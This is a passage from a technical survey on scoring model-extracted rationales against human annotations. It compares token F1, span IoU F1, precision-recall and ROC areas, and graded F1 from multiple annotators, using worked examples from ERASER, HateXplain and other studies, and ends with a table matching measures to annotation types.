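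The evidence may also be outside the text. Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, trained a model to sort disaster tweets into five classes, such as damage to infrastructure, using each tweet's text and attached image. The words it selected had a token F1 of 0.826, but people who saw only those words chose the right class in 64% of cases in one set of ten tweets and 60% in another. Without images, the model's classification F1 fell from 82.2% to 64.3%.

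Overlap between the classes may have caused some of the human errors. Still, the study shows that readers can lack the information they need to recover the label even when the extracted words closely match the human annotations. Token recall can't detect this, because its denominator includes only evidence that people could mark. Annotators could flag documents whose text does not state the reason, so that evaluators can score them separately.

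### Scattered selections and continuous marks

Wagner and Foster compared human marks with the output of two automatic methods, LIME and a gradient method. They trained BERT to judge the sentiment of restaurant and laptop reviews, one sentence and one aspect at a time. Human annotators marked the phrases that expressed an opinion about that aspect.

Of the human rationales, 82.4% were a single continuous span. When the methods selected half the sentence, only 8.3% of the gradient method's selections and 8.9% of LIME's were continuous. More than half of each method's selections had at least four separate pieces.

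Token F1 peaked at about 60% when the methods selected roughly half of the input. This is poor evidence of agreement, because selecting every word gave an F1 of 60.6%. Neither method beat that figure consistently across the 12 classifiers.

Choosing the best rationale length for each sentence raised F1 to 81.1% for the gradient method and 84.2% for LIME, so using a fixed length accounts for much of the disagreement. But this uses the human marks to choose the length, so it would also raise the score of a random ranking.

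Some of the remaining disagreement may not be a fault. The automatic methods often selected words that name the aspect, such as "service", which the annotators generally left out. A classifier may need those words to find the relevant opinion in a sentence that praises the location and criticises the service.

### Span overlap with a threshold

Span F1 compares whole passages. DeYoung and colleagues measure the match between a selected span $A$ and a marked span $B$ by intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either:

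$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A selected span counts as a match if its IoU with any marked span is above 0.5. Precision, recall and F1 then count matching spans instead of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues allow partial matches because one extra token would spoil an exact match but usually wouldn't change the meaning.

Suppose a person marks tokens 1 to 10. One model selects tokens 3 to 9, and another selects 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Both selections have a token F1 of 0.82. The first is a single span with an IoU of 0.7, so its span F1 is 1. The second is split into four pieces, none with an IoU above 0.2, so its span F1 is 0.

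On ERASER's movie reviews, the two measures disagree about whether training on human marks improved the rationales from Lei and colleagues' design.

| Training | Classification F1 | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without human marks | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.012 |
| With human marks | 0.914 | 0.285 | 0.124 |

Training on human marks lowered token F1 by 0.037 but raised span F1 about tenfold. A reader who saw only token F1 would conclude that the human marks had made the rationales worse.

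Neither model did well. People marked about 19% of the text in the validation reviews, and if the test reviews are similar, selecting the whole review would give a token F1 of 0.32. The span F1 of 0.012 could result from selecting scattered words or spans much longer than the human ones. Knowing how much of the text each model selected would help distinguish these explanations.

The threshold can also have arbitrary effects. Suppose an annotator marks the restaurant comment as one 11-word span. Selecting "and I like it very much" gives an IoU of 6/11 (0.55) and counts as a complete success, while selecting "The food is very delicious" gives 5/11 (0.45) and counts as a complete failure.

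Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the threshold by averaging the best IoU for each selected span to get precision, and for each marked span to get recall. On the movie reviews, they compared Shapley value sampling with MaRC, a method that encourages neighbouring words to have similar scores. When each method selected as many tokens as people had marked, their token F1 scores were almost the same (0.426 for Shapley and 0.423 for MaRC), but MaRC's span F1 was 0.118 and Shapley's was 0.020.

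MaRC's selections were more like human ones in form, but its comprehensiveness was 0.478, compared with 0.827 for Shapley. A better span score therefore does not show that an explanation is more faithful.

Papers should also define the measure, because "IoU-F1" can mean different things. In an appendix, Muscato and colleagues define it as $2 \cdot \text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, with IoU computed from all the selected and marked tokens together. For $a$ selected tokens, $b$ marked tokens and $o$ shared ones, this is

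$$\frac{2o/(a+b-o)}{1 + o/(a+b-o)} = \frac{2o}{a+b},$$

which is ordinary token F1. Their printed IoU-F1 and token F1 scores differ, so they evidently used another definition for the results, probably the threshold version that they describe in the main text.

### Scoring a ranking of tokens

Many explanation methods give each token a score, so the evaluator has to choose how many tokens to count as selected. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this choice. The evaluator ranks the tokens by score, computes precision and recall as the selection grows one token at a time, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A method does well if it ranks the marked tokens near the top.

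The area is hard to interpret without a random baseline. In ERASER, random scores have an area of 0.014 on Evidence Inference, 0.259 on the movie reviews and 0.594 on CoS-E. LIME is therefore worse than random on CoS-E, at 0.544, and slightly better than random on the movie reviews, at 0.280, even though its area on CoS-E is much higher.

Mihaila reports token F1 alongside the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random marked token ranks above a random unmarked one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset, which makes it easier to compare across datasets. But it can be high for a poor ranking when people marked few tokens. If 10 of 1,000 tokens are marked and a method ranks them 41st to 50th, its AUROC is 0.96, even though a reader would have to go through 40 unmarked tokens before reaching a marked one. The area under the precision-recall curve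 is only about 0.12.

Length-matched F1 scores a method's k top-ranked tokens, where k is the number of tokens people marked in the same document. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal because the selected and marked sets are the same size. This prevents a method from winning because its default length suits the annotations. But the length comes from the human annotations, which wouldn't be available in real use. Length-matched F1 measures how well a method ranks tokens, while ordinary F1 also tests whether it selects a suitable amount of text.

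Brinner and Zarrieß also average F1 over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text. This avoids using the human annotations to set the length, but most of the lengths are wrong for any given document. If people marked a fifth of a text, even a perfect ranking would average only about 0.58, so these scores are not comparable with ordinary F1.

All of these measures still count tokens equally. If people marked both "the" and "not", a ranking gets the same score whichever of the two it puts higher.

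### Graded marks

A majority vote discards words that only one of three annotators marked, even if that person had a good reason. Muscato and colleagues give the example of a HateXplain post attacking people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. The majority vote keeps six words but drops "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which only the annotator who chose "offensive" had marked.

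One model selected exactly the six majority words and predicted "hate speech". Another selected all nine words that anyone had marked and predicted "offensive". Against the majority vote, their F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.80. The second model scores 0.20 lower because it also selected three words that only one person had marked, even though that person gave them as reasons for the label the model predicted.

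Graded marks keep this information by giving each word a value equal to the share of annotators who marked it. The evaluator can then replace the counts of shared and marked tokens with sums of these values. If $v_t$ is the value of token $t$ and $S$ is the set of selected tokens,

$$F_1^{\text{graded}} = \frac{2\sum_{t \in S} v_t}{|S| + \sum_t v_t}.$$

The six-word selection now scores 0.86 and the nine-word selection 0.83. No selection can score higher than 0.86 on this post, because the annotators disagree and no single selection can match them all. A paper that uses this measure should therefore also report the highest possible score.

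Muscato and colleagues compute an area under the precision-recall curve with graded marks instead of using this formula, and their results show how much the choice of measure can matter. One model they tested, MRP, learns to predict hidden human marks before it learns to classify posts. Training it on the union of the annotators' marks instead of the majority vote raised its token F1 on HateXplain from 0.504 to 0.534 but lowered its graded area from 0.745 to 0.239.

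Across about ten models on HateXplain, the graded area had a correlation of 0.50 with token F1 and 0.01 with span F1. These correlations are rough because the sample is small and each model was trained with a single random seed, but they don't support substituting one measure for another.

In HateXplain, the average IoU between annotators was 0.35, which corresponds to a token F1 of at most about 0.52. Several models score higher than that against the annotators' majority vote, so a model can score high even though the annotators often chose different words.

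Graded marks also have a weakness when annotators disagree about the label. In the immigration post, they average reasons for "hate speech" with reasons for "offensive". Grading each label separately would fix this, but it requires more than three annotators per post.

### Which measure to use

Evaluators should choose the main measure before they see the results, since another choice may reverse the ranking.

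| Annotations and model | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences marked, model selects words | Token precision | The share of marked sentences from which the model selected an opinion, and how often it missed a negation |
| Phrases marked, model selects passages | Span F1, with its definition and threshold | Token F1 and the share of text selected |
| Single words marked, model selects words | Token F1 | Errors on negations; span F1 adds little here |
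| Any yes-or-no marks, model scores every token | Area under the precision-recall curve | The area for random scores, and length-matched F1 |
| Several sufficient reasons, marked separately | Best F1 against any one reason | The share of all reasons found, if readers need every one |
| Links between words in two texts | F1 over links, allowing partial matches | Token F1, if the model doesn't produce links |
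| Several annotators who often disagree | Graded F1 or graded area | The highest possible score, agreement between the annotators, and results for each label |
| Reason missing from the text or found in an image | How often people can recover the label from the selection | The same figure for people who see the whole input |
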